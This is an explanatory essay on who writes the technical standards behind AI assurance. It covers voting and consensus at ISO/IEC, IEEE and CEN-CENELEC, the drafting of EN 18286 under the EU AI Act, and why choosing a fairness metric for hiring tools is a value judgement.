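# Who should set the standards for AI assurance

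## AI assurance, standards and the bodies that write them

AI assurance is the practice of checking claims about an AI system against a stated criterion and reporting the result to others. A hospital cannot tell just by looking at a diagnostic program whether it works as well as its maker claims, and a regulator cannot tell just by looking at a credit-scoring model whether it treats applicants lawfully. Someone has to test the system, or examine how its developer built and manages it, and report the findings. The criterion often comes from a technical standard, which is a published document of requirements or methods. Private organisations write most of these standards. Governments have begun to build AI law around them, so who should write them has become a political question.

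### The four parts of an assurance check

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, document, product or organisation. Accountants define it more exactly. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial figures, a practitioner gathers evidence to state a conclusion about how well something meets criteria. The conclusion is meant for people other than the party responsible for what was assessed.

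Every assurance check has a claim, a criterion, evidence and a checker. The claim might be that software shortlists job applicants without discriminating between men and women. The criterion is the benchmark that gives "without discriminating" a testable meaning. Evidence can be test results, records of the training data or the developer's internal paperwork, and the IAASB asks about both its quantity and its quality. Practitioners also have to tell readers how thorough the check was. "Reasonable" assurance means they have reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and give a positive opinion. "Limited" assurance means they have done less work and report only whether they found anything to suggest a material error.

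According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), those who can check an AI system include the firm that develops it, the firm that deploys it and independent providers. The roadmap estimates that the British assurance market had more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, with independent providers making up a fairly small part of it.

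The criterion is the easiest of the four parts to overlook. Suppose an employer uses software to shortlist applicants for welding jobs, and a larger share of the male applicants than of the female applicants hold a welding licence. The software shortlists licensed men and women at the same rate and rejects everyone without a licence. One auditor fails the software because her criterion is that men and women who apply should have similar chances of being shortlisted. Another passes it because his criterion is that equally qualified men and women should have similar chances. Both auditors worked from the same records, and neither made a mistake. More evidence would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what fairness requires rather than what the software does.

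ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns its members that different criteria applied to the same subject yield different evaluations. In its example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. ICAEW wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Even a law can be too vague. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under the law's wording. If they could, somebody has to write something more specific before an auditor can start. A legal duty not to discriminate, with no further detail, would not give the two auditors of the welding software shared criteria.

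Technical standards usually fill that gap. Accountants may also draw up criteria for a single job, as long as the people relying on the report can see them, so the UK government's claim that "without standards we have advice, not assurance" is a little too strong. But one-off criteria don't make one company's result comparable with another's.

### What a standard is, and what it is not

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, according to HZN, the Croatian national standards body. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest, and does not require unanimity. The European Union's law on standard-setting,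 *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), also defines a standard as something "with which compliance is not compulsory". American federal agencies use *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (2017) from OMB, the White House budget office. The circular expressly excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics.

Standards differ a great deal in what they cover, and three kinds matter for assurance.

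- **Management-system standards** cover how an organisation works: who answers for risk, what staff must record, how often managers review it. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023.
- **Test-method standards** cover how to measure a property, so that two laboratories examining the same system can compare their figures.
- **Performance standards** cover what result is good enough. In OMB's definition they state the required results and the criteria for verifying them, and leave the method of getting there open.

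To meet a management-system standard, the employer with the shortlisting software would need a procedure for finding and handling bias. A test-method standard would supply the formula for comparing men's and women's chances of being shortlisted, and a performance standard would set the largest gap allowed. An employer could have an excellent procedure and still use a biased tool. ICAEW makes a related point about ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security. It does not consider the standard a suitable criterion on its own, as somebody must first turn it into specific objectives for the organisation under review.

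Standards that set acceptable levels are the least developed kind for AI. The UK government's guide uses a bias audit as an example and lists published documents that could help at each step. For deciding how much bias is acceptable, it lists the same two documents as for measuring bias. One of them, ISO/IEC TR 24027, is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. An auditor who wants a threshold has to find it elsewhere. In September 2025, the UK government acknowledged that it was unclear what requirements AI systems and the people assuring them should have to meet, because technical standards for AI were still developing.

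Standards get confused with other documents, such as laws, which bind everyone they cover. The Jean Monnet Program's teaching material on world trade rules distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. A product that breaks a technical regulation cannot lawfully be sold, while one that doesn't meet a standard can, though customers may avoid it. Legislators can narrow the difference by attaching legal benefits to a standard, and buyers can require compliance with it in a contract.

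"Code of practice" is a looser term for guidance on meeting a duty, and a code need not go through a standards body. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Following it does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that certain European standards, which are also voluntary, can carry. A company policy is an even weaker criterion. An auditor can check a firm against its own code of conduct, and ICAEW accepts such codes as possible criteria, but the firm alone writes the code and can change it, so a good result shows an outsider only that the firm followed its own rules.

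### The bodies, their members and their money

Most formal standard-setting depends on national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain and DS in Denmark. A company, university or charity that wants a say in an ISO standard takes part in its national body's committee rather than joining ISO itself. The committee decides the national position and nominates experts.

**ISO** is the federation of these national bodies. It had 172 members and published 1,533 new standards in 2024, according to its review of that year, *Shaping the future through standards*. Its revenue was 49.9 million Swiss francs, including 22.6 million from membership fees, 14.9 million in royalties from members that sell ISO standards in their own countries, and 7.0 million from ISO's own net sales. Selling documents therefore brought in about 44% of revenue.

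**The IEC**, founded in 1906, does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. The IEC (2026) reported 89 member countries for 2025 and 78 affiliates that can use its work without paying for membership. It depends on sales more than ISO does. Its operating income was 36.1 million francs, of which 17.2 million came from net sales and royalties, 13.2 million from members' dues and 5.2 million from its testing and certification systems. It also paid 11.8 million francs in royalties to its national committees, so they too have a stake in the price of standards. The first risk it lists is disruption of its business model "if Standards become free of charge".

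ISO and the IEC share an AI committee, SC 42, which dates from 2017 and has its secretariat at ANSI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, describes it as the focal point for AI standards within both organisations. Its members are national bodies. Outside organisations "in liaison" can read the committee's documents and contribute but cannot vote. ISO's list of them includes the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the World Economic Forum. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a narrower status that admits it to working groups.

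**IEEE**, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association based in the United States that people join directly rather than through a national body. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), runs some projects for individuals and others for organisations. The *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* sets the annual fee for an individual at $68 for IEEE members and $306 for everyone else. Organisations pay by size, from $4,200 for small companies, universities, nonprofits and government agencies up to $16,000 for corporations with more than $500 million in revenue. These dues pay for project management and administration, as IEEE SA's *The Entity Standards Development Process FAQs* explain, and organisations must pay them to take part in a project for organisations. Individuals can work on a project for individuals without a paid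 membership. IEEE also sells its standards, with discounts for member organisations. The top membership fee is trivial for a large technology company. The greater cost of gaining influence in any of these bodies is the time staff spend at meetings.

**CEN and CENELEC** are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, and their members are also national bodies. A third European organisation, ETSI, handles telecommunications and lets companies join directly. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, **JTC 21**, with a Danish secretariat. Its tasks are to adopt international standards where they suit Europe and to write new ones that support EU law. The European Commission asked for a separate European standard in place of ISO/IEC 42001 because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

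Experts join JTC 21 by applying through their national bodies. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith counts hundreds of them from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. Smith chairs an industry consortium on AI quality and knows the committee well, but his count does not show who employs the experts. Funding comes from national members, who also sell the finished standards, and from the EU. The Commission has awarded CEN and CENELEC several grants specifically for the AI Act standards. Through a separate programme, StandICT.eu, it has provided more than €7 million to over 900 European experts who work on all kinds of digital standards.

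**NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, funded by Congress. Its appropriation for 2026 was $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for research and measurement on AI. The American member of ISO is ANSI, a private nonprofit, rather than NIST. NIST describes the American approach as "reliance on private sector leadership", with federal agencies contributing to particular projects. Its staff do measurement research, sit on standards committees and publish voluntary guidance. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The department announced the change in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

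### Accountability to a standard, and accountability for it

Discussions of AI standards use "accountability" for two relationships, one of which is between a company and a standard. The company claims to meet the standard, a checker compares the claim with the evidence, and customers, regulators or courts can act if the evidence does not support it. The UK government means this kind of accountability when it describes assurance as a way of making verifiable claims that others can hold organisations to.

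The relationship between the people who write a standard and the public who live with it is much less direct. ISO and the IEC answer to their national members, and IEEE to its own membership. The IEC gives each member country one vote and requires each to commit to representing all its national stakeholders, so how well a consumer group or a trade union is heard depends on the national committee.

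European law imposes duties on standard-setting that do not apply to ISO, the IEC or IEEE. The European Union names "independence from special interests" among the founding principles of its standards system, alongside transparency, openness and consensus. European and national standards bodies must publish a work programme every year. The European organisations must also "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumer organisations and environmental and social groups, but need not guarantee any of them a seat. If a member state or the European Parliament believes that a standard written to support an EU law does not satisfy that law, it can object formally, and the Commission must then decide whether the standard keeps its official recognition.

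A company can be fully accountable in the first sense while nobody is accountable in the second. Suppose a committee had adopted the second auditor's criterion for the welding software as a standard, and an honest auditor confirms that the employer meets it. An unlicensed applicant may think that the employer should have offered training and that the criterion wrongly ignores unequal access to licences, but under the standard she has no complaint against the employer or the auditor. Her complaint is against the committee, and she may have no way to bring it.

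## How ISO, IEEE and CEN-CENELEC reach consensus

The committee in the welding example needed consensus to publish its criterion, so the applicant's best chance of changing it came before publication, through someone who took part in the drafting or voting. ISO, the IEC, IEEE, CEN and CENELEC all call their standards consensus-based and hold a final ballot. The voters are countries in ISO, the IEC, CEN and CENELEC, and people or companies in IEEE.

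### What consensus means

CEN and CENELEC use the same definition of consensus as ISO and the IEC. The full wording appears in CEN's guide to voting practice, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. It requires that no important interest still opposes the text on a substantial issue, and that the committee has tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Applying the definition takes considerable judgement. Suppose a women's organisation tells the committee at every meeting that the welding criterion ignores unequal access to licences. Its opposition is sustained, but the committee's chair must still decide whether the issue is substantial and whether one organisation is an important part of the interests concerned. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the chair must be impartial and has no vote. If the chair cannot bring about consensus and doubt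 remains, the committee can decide by a majority of its national members, as long as it records the opposition. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the joint rulebook of the two international bodies, sustained opposition is likewise not a right of veto. The women's organisation can expect a hearing and an answer, but it cannot stop the draft alone.

At the end of the process, CEN measures consensus by counting its members' votes. The definition of consensus refers to interests, but the members vote as countries, so the European count doesn't show whether a national body overrode its own trade unions or consumer groups before voting yes.

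### ISO and the IEC: one country, one vote

An ISO or IEC standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must approve it. Participating members are national bodies that have committed to working on the committee's projects and voting on its drafts. Four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to take an active part in the project. The February 2026 issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that SC 42, the joint AI committee, had just approved a proposal for a standard on evaluating large language models.

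A working group then writes the text. National bodies nominate its experts, but the experts speak for themselves. When the group has a reasonably complete version, the committee circulates it to its national members for comment as a committee draft. The committee's leaders judge whether the members agree. If the leaders are unsure, a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote is enough to move on.

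At the enquiry stage, every national body has 12 weeks to vote on the draft international standard. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. Suppose 30 participating members vote, with 21 in favour and nine against. That is 70% approval, which meets the two-thirds requirement. If ten other national bodies also vote, two of them against, then 11 of the 40 votes are negative, or 27.5%, and the draft fails.

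The committee answers the comments from the enquiry. If it makes technical changes, it puts a final draft to an eight-week ballot with the same thresholds, in which national bodies can only accept or reject the text. If the enquiry succeeded and the committee made no technical changes, it can publish without this ballot.

The stages take time even when nobody objects strongly. ISO registered the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for how AI systems should log events, on 17 September 2025. Translation took two months, and voting ran from 18 November to 10 February 2026. The standard was still listed as unfinished in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government portal on quality and standards.

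### IEEE: individuals or companies

IEEE's Standards Board approves a project, and a working group drafts the standard. Engineers, academics, lawyers and anyone else who joins a project for individuals take part in their own names. In a project for organisations, each company, university or agency has one vote, whatever its size.

When the working group has finished, IEEE forms a separate balloting group from members of its standards association who ask to join. Many of them will have had no part in the drafting. In a ballot of individuals, people who are not members can pay a fee for that ballot alone. The IEEE SA operations manual sets three conditions for approval:

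- at least 75% of the group must return a ballot
- fewer than 30% of the returned ballots can be abstentions
- at least 75% of those voting yes or no must vote yes.

If 80 people in a group of 100 return a ballot and 10 of them abstain, the draft needs 53 of the other 70 votes.

Someone who votes no is expected to explain what change would make them vote yes. The drafters respond to each comment. If they alter the substance of the text, or if an objector is still unsatisfied, they send the draft round again with the outstanding objections attached, and everyone in the balloting group can reconsider their vote. An objector who persuades nobody on the working group can therefore still put the argument to all the other voters. The Standards Board makes the final decision, based on whether the group followed the procedure, and does not reopen the technical debate.

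The best-known AI standards from this system are the IEEE 7000 series, on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process in which design teams identify the people a system will affect, ask what they value, rank those values and turn them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different audiences, such as users and accident investigators, so that an assessor can state which level a system reaches. IEEE 7003 covers algorithmic bias.

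Individuals wrote and voted on IEEE 7000, so a philosopher with a view on how to rank values could argue for it in the working group without first persuading a national committee. This openness can also favour large employers. A company that pays ten engineers to take part may have ten voters in a ballot of individuals, but would have only one in a ballot of organisations. IEEE tries to limit this by requiring participants to disclose their affiliations and the balloting group to have a balance of interests. A 75% threshold is also less demanding than it looks, because voters opt in and none of them has to represent people who never heard of the project.

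At least on paper, CEN and CENELEC require a national delegation to one of their committees to present a national view that takes account of all the interests affected.

The two kinds of system sometimes publish the same standard. In 2022, ISO and the IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, so a document written by individuals gained the backing of national bodies.

### From working-group draft to formal vote in Europe

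European standards also begin in working groups. CEN-CENELEC's rules describe the experts there as serving "in a personal capacity", although national bodies appoint most of them. The rules advise experts to know their country's position, so that national bodies are less likely to reject the draft later. European organisations with observer status, including those representing consumers and workers, can also appoint experts to working groups but have no vote on the committee.

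Once the chair decides the committee has reached consensus on a draft, CEN or CENELEC opens a public enquiry. It lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for an extension before it starts. National bodies publish the draft, collect comments in their own countries and vote. CEN (2025) reported that 31 national bodies (91.2%) had an online platform for comments. The committee must then decide what to do about each comment, and should make it as easy as possible for commenters to attend any meeting where their comments are discussed.

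If the result at enquiry is negative, the committee can revise the text and send it to the next stage, or hold a second enquiry. If the second enquiry also shows no consensus, the committee must abandon the project or consider publishing the text as a different kind of document, such as a technical specification, which does not oblige countries to withdraw their own conflicting standards.

The next stage is the formal vote, which lasts eight weeks and cannot be extended. National bodies vote yes or no without conditions and must justify a no. The committee can correct obvious editorial errors in the approved text. It can make other changes only in exceptional cases, to prevent a deficient standard, and only with permission from the Technical Board that supervises its work.

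The thresholds depend on which organisation leads the project. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes, with fixed weights from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. CEN, which ran the votes on the quality management standard for the AI Act, requires 55% of the countries voting to be in favour, and those countries must hold at least 65% of the combined population of all that voted. Abstaining countries are left out of both calculations. If all 34 CEN members vote, a draft can therefore pass as "consensus" with 15 of them opposed, provided the other 19 meet the population threshold.

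Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice when the European Commission has asked for a standard to support EU law, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which are the EU states plus Norway and Iceland. They changed their rules to comply with a 2022 amendment to EU law. If the EEA members approve the draft, it passes regardless of the full membership's vote. If only the full membership approves it, the committee discusses it again and the Technical Board looks for a compromise. If that fails, the EEA members decide by a weighted vote. Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia can take part in the debate, but they cannot block a standard for EU law or force one through.

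### A draft that most countries support and that still fails

A hypothetical vote shows how much the population test matters. Suppose the Commission has requested a standard on bias, and all 34 CEN members vote on the draft. Germany, France, Italy and Spain vote against it, and the other 30 vote in favour. The population figures CEN uses for 2026 give the following result.

| | All 34 members | 29 EEA members | Needed |
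|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in favour | 30 (88.2%) | 25 (86.2%) | 55% |
| Population in favour | 368.5 million of 628.3 million (58.6%) | 196.3 million of 456.2 million (43.0%) | 65% |

The draft passes easily by number of countries but fails by population in both counts, so CEN rejects it. ISO would have approved it on the same votes, because four negative votes out of 34 are only 11.8%.

If Spain changed its vote, the countries in favour would have 66.4% of the population of all members, which is just enough, but only 53.7% of the EEA population. Because the two counts give different results, the draft would go back to the committee for discussion. The wider count passes only because it includes Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EEA.

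A group of large countries can stop a European standard that nearly every other country wants. Small countries have some protection too, because the four largest EEA members cannot pass a draft without the support of many others.

### How international texts become European standards

Before European committees start writing a standard, CEN-CENELEC's rules require them to find out whether ISO or the IEC has published something Europe could accept, or whether the work could be done at international level. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 governs this cooperation between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 governs it between CENELEC and the IEC.

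The simplest way for CEN and CENELEC to produce a standard is to adopt an international one. They held an enquiry until 12 February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001, though not as a standard to support the AI Act. A committee can also adopt an international text with European changes, known in the rules as "common modifications".

Under parallel development, an international and a European committee vote on the same draft at the same time. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, followed this process, with SC 42 leading. ETUC expected the standard to support at least part of Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers record-keeping, if the Commission approves it. National bodies from outside Europe therefore vote on a text that may support European law.

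If no suitable international work exists, the Europeans write their own standard, as they did with EN 18286, the quality management standard. It reached public enquiry in October 2025, a few weeks before the logging standard, as Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Such standards still borrow a great deal from international work. The draft took many of its definitions from ISO and the IEC, and an annex matched its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 so that a company using one standard could reuse its work for the other.

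National bodies must publish every European standard unchanged as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. If the European standard adopts an ISO or IEC text, its later review also takes place at ISO or the IEC. A decision in an international committee can therefore change the national standards of 34 European countries.

### The drafting of EN 18286

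EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. The October 2025 draft, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covered management responsibility, staff competence, data, testing, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. "Quality" in this draft meant compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. An annex described how to consult people about fundamental rights, but CEN labelled it "informative", so it imposed no requirements.

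The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, and the national bodies rejected the draft. It missed both the country and population thresholds, so it did worse than the hypothetical draft about bias.

A unanimous working group could be followed within about three months by a failed national vote because different people were deciding. The experts had agreed in a personal capacity. The national bodies had also heard from organisations in their own countries that had no expert in the group, many of which were seeing the full text for the first time.

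The project's editor proposed a response to every comment, and the working group scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March for requests to reconsider those responses. The revised text then went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June. Formal votes last eight weeks, so the committee must have finished the text by mid-April. This time the draft passed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, with contributing from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the Commission's decision on the standard, which gained legal effect when the decision was published in October.

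The scope of the standard changed between the enquiry and the formal vote. The October draft was for any "organizations that provide AI systems". The later scope adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that market high-risk AI systems or put them into service, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement. This brings it into line with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires only providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

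The final scope also omits "improvement" from the draft's "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. Management-system standards normally call for continual improvement, so the committee may have removed the word to avoid requiring more than the law does. Readers cannot tell from the scope alone how much of the draft's clause on improvement survived. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate on them, so outsiders cannot trace either change to a particular comment or country.

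The obligation to adopt European standards also applies to CEN members outside the EU. Britain left the EU in 2020, but its national standards body, BSI, is still a member of CEN. On 23 July, BSI announced BS EN 18286, the British edition of EN 18286 (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026).

### The October 2025 acceleration measures

While the working group was agreeing on EN 18286, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC were meeting to discuss how late the other drafts were. The standards for the AI Act had been due in August 2025. Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the task, the effort of building consensus in a large and diverse committee, and a request for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". At the time, the Act's main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, a date the EU has since postponed.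 The Commission was pressing for the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue".

On 30 September, the Boards stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Between 14 and 16 October, they adopted two more measures, which they described as exceptional. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry on it produced a positive result.

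CEN-CENELEC's ordinary rules already let a committee skip the formal vote when the enquiry is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. The October measure changes when the committee deals with the comments. Normally it works through them before publication, and if any of them leads to a technical change, the new text needs a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that JTC 21 will instead deal with them in the next version, which it will start work on immediately after publishing the current one.

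The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that several members of JTC 21 warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics objected to both the smaller drafting group and the shortened steps. A working group would normally write the draft itself, but under the measures it receives one from the small group "for information and final comments", after the main choices have been made.

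CEN and CENELEC replied that they had to balance speed against inclusiveness, and that the measures were temporary. They had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standard-setting. The working groups would still see every draft, and the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. According to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 also took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

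The reply is convincing on one of the two conditions in the definition of consensus. An enquiry with a real vote does test whether important interests still oppose a draft, and national bodies showed they are willing to vote no when they rejected the draft of EN 18286. The reply is much weaker on the other condition, that the committee should try to take all views into account. If EN 18286 had narrowly passed its enquiry, JTC 21 could have published the October text and left all 1,288 comments for a later edition, by which time companies would have built their procedures around the first. Because the vote failed, the committee had to respond to the comments before it could publish.

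The measure also gives a national body that likes a draft but wants corrections a reason to vote no. Ordinarily, it would vote yes and send comments, knowing that the committee had to consider them before publication. Now a yes vote may help postpone those comments. Although the measure is meant to save time, it could lead to more failed enquiries.

CEN and CENELEC are also under pressure to develop standards faster outside AI, and are reforming how they develop European standards in general. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* lists streamlined voting stages among the changes, which the organisations say they can make without compromising consensus. Whether parts of the October package remain in use after the AI Act standards are finished will depend on that reform.

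### Where the other drafts stand

JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Besides EN 18286, the published ones include EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Nearly all the standards that would set out the technical detail of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were still drafts. The Commission reviews these drafts before they go to public enquiry, so it can influence the text even though it has no vote.

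| Draft | Subject | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026; three separate parts by July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | With the Commission for preview, November 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
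| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Types of computer vision task | At public enquiry, July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, from SC 42 | Enquiry ended 10 February 2026; under development in July |

ETUC reported the last known steps for most of these drafts, and the enquiry on computer vision comes from a list kept by CYS, the Cypriot standards body. JTC 21 has also reorganised some of the work. In February, prEN 18229 had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, and accuracy and robustness no longer appeared under that number in Luxembourg's list of major projects.

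In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a target of making the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. A draft due to reach the Commission only in mid-June would have had about six months to get through the Commission's review, a 12-week enquiry and publication. It could meet the target only if the enquiry succeeded at the first attempt and JTC 21 left the comments for the next edition.

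## When a technical requirement is also a value judgement

EU product law relies on lawmakers to decide what a product must achieve and on committees such as JTC 21 to work out the technical means. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes how EU institutions try to protect this division of labour by writing legal requirements precisely. The law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so a committee does not have to decide how much noise people should put up with. The Commission similarly described the future standards for the AI Act as "precise technical solutions".

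The AI Act requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", and it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". It sets no numerical threshold for either, as a decibel limit does for noise, so someone else has to decide what those words mean for a particular system.

### Measuring a result and judging it

A measurement question is about what a system does, such as how often a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants. Better data and methods bring people closer to agreement on the answer. An acceptability question is about whether the result is good enough. Two laboratories can measure the same noise level from a boat while its owner and the people living beside the lake still disagree about whether it is too loud.

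Older product standards also involve both technical questions and value judgements. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer organisation, told Galvagna about an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. ANEC had evidence from burns hospitals that the usual temperatures were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini believes they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. The committee's choice of temperature limit was also a decision about how many burns to accept for the sake of cheaper appliances.

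People disagree about which measure shows that an AI hiring tool is unfair, and reasonable measures can give opposite results for the same tool. Standards for boats and appliances mostly avoid this difficulty, because everyone agrees, for example, that a hotter surface is more likely to burn someone.

### One hiring tool, three measures

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. Sixty of the applicants from group A are qualified, as are 30 of those from group B. A hiring tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

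| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Total selected | 52 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Qualified share of those selected | 92% | 77% |

An auditor who compares error rates will pass the tool, because a qualified applicant has the same 80% chance of being selected in either group, and an unqualified one has the same 10% chance.

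An auditor who compares selection rates will fail it. Group B's rate is 31% and group A's is 52%, which gives a ratio of 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule used in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory.

A third auditor might look only at the people the tool selected. Of these, 92% of those from group A are qualified, but only 77% of those from group B. If the auditor requires selected candidates from both groups to be equally likely to be qualified, the tool fails again.

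A more accurate tool would not solve the problem. A perfect one would select exactly the 60 qualified applicants from group A and the 30 from group B, so its selection ratio would be 0.50, worse than before. The developer could reach 0.80 with equal error rates by making the tool less accurate. If it still selected 80% of the qualified applicants, it would have to select about 38% of the unqualified ones in each group. More than half of those selected from group B would then be unqualified.

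The developer could also change how the tool treats group B alone. To satisfy the four-fifths rule while group A stays at 52, the tool must select at least 42 people from group B. Only 30 people in group B are qualified, so at least 12 of those selected would be unqualified, and the error rates would no longer match. To make the shortlist equally reliable for both groups, the tool would instead have to select fewer people from group B. If it selected two unqualified people from group B instead of seven, 24 of the 26 selected would be qualified, the same 92% as in group A. But the selection ratio would fall to 0.50, and an unqualified applicant from group B would have a 3% chance of selection, compared with 10% in group A.

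As long as the groups differ in how many of their applicants are qualified, the developer has to give up some kind of equality. Whoever picks the metric therefore decides whether the tool passes. The example also assumes that everyone knows who is qualified, which leaves out the earlier choice of how to decide that. In the welding case, the rejected applicant complained that a licence should not have settled who was qualified.

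Choosing the threshold is just as much a value judgement, and the American rule is now politically disputed. In June, the US Justice Department issued a legal opinion concluding that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Rescinding them would probably remove the four-fifths rule from federal guidance. Calculating the ratio more accurately would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether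 unintended unequal results are wrong.

### What committee members declined to decide

Members of JTC 21 saw this problem before the AI Act became law. Galvagna interviewed several of them, along with people from trade unions and consumer groups, and concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the hard questions about rights.

James Davenport, who represented BSI on the committee, used hiring software as his example. He pointed out that no British or EU law specifies whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women, reflect the proportions among the applicants, or follow another pattern. With 100 applicants from each group, as in the example above, the first two both give equal numbers. A list reflecting the qualified applicants would have twice as many people from group A. A programmer has to choose one, because "no answer is not good enough for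 a computer programme". Davenport thought it unreasonable for policymakers who had not produced a definition themselves to ask standards bodies for one.

Ansgar Koene, another BSI representative, said the experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy". He sensed that they felt they "do not have the right" to define social norms. His working group concentrated on procedures and documents that would help public authorities check a system against thresholds the authorities had set. Adam Leon Smith had seen the same reluctance in an international committee on algorithmic bias, which often discussed fairness but left it undefined because its meaning varied too much between cultures.

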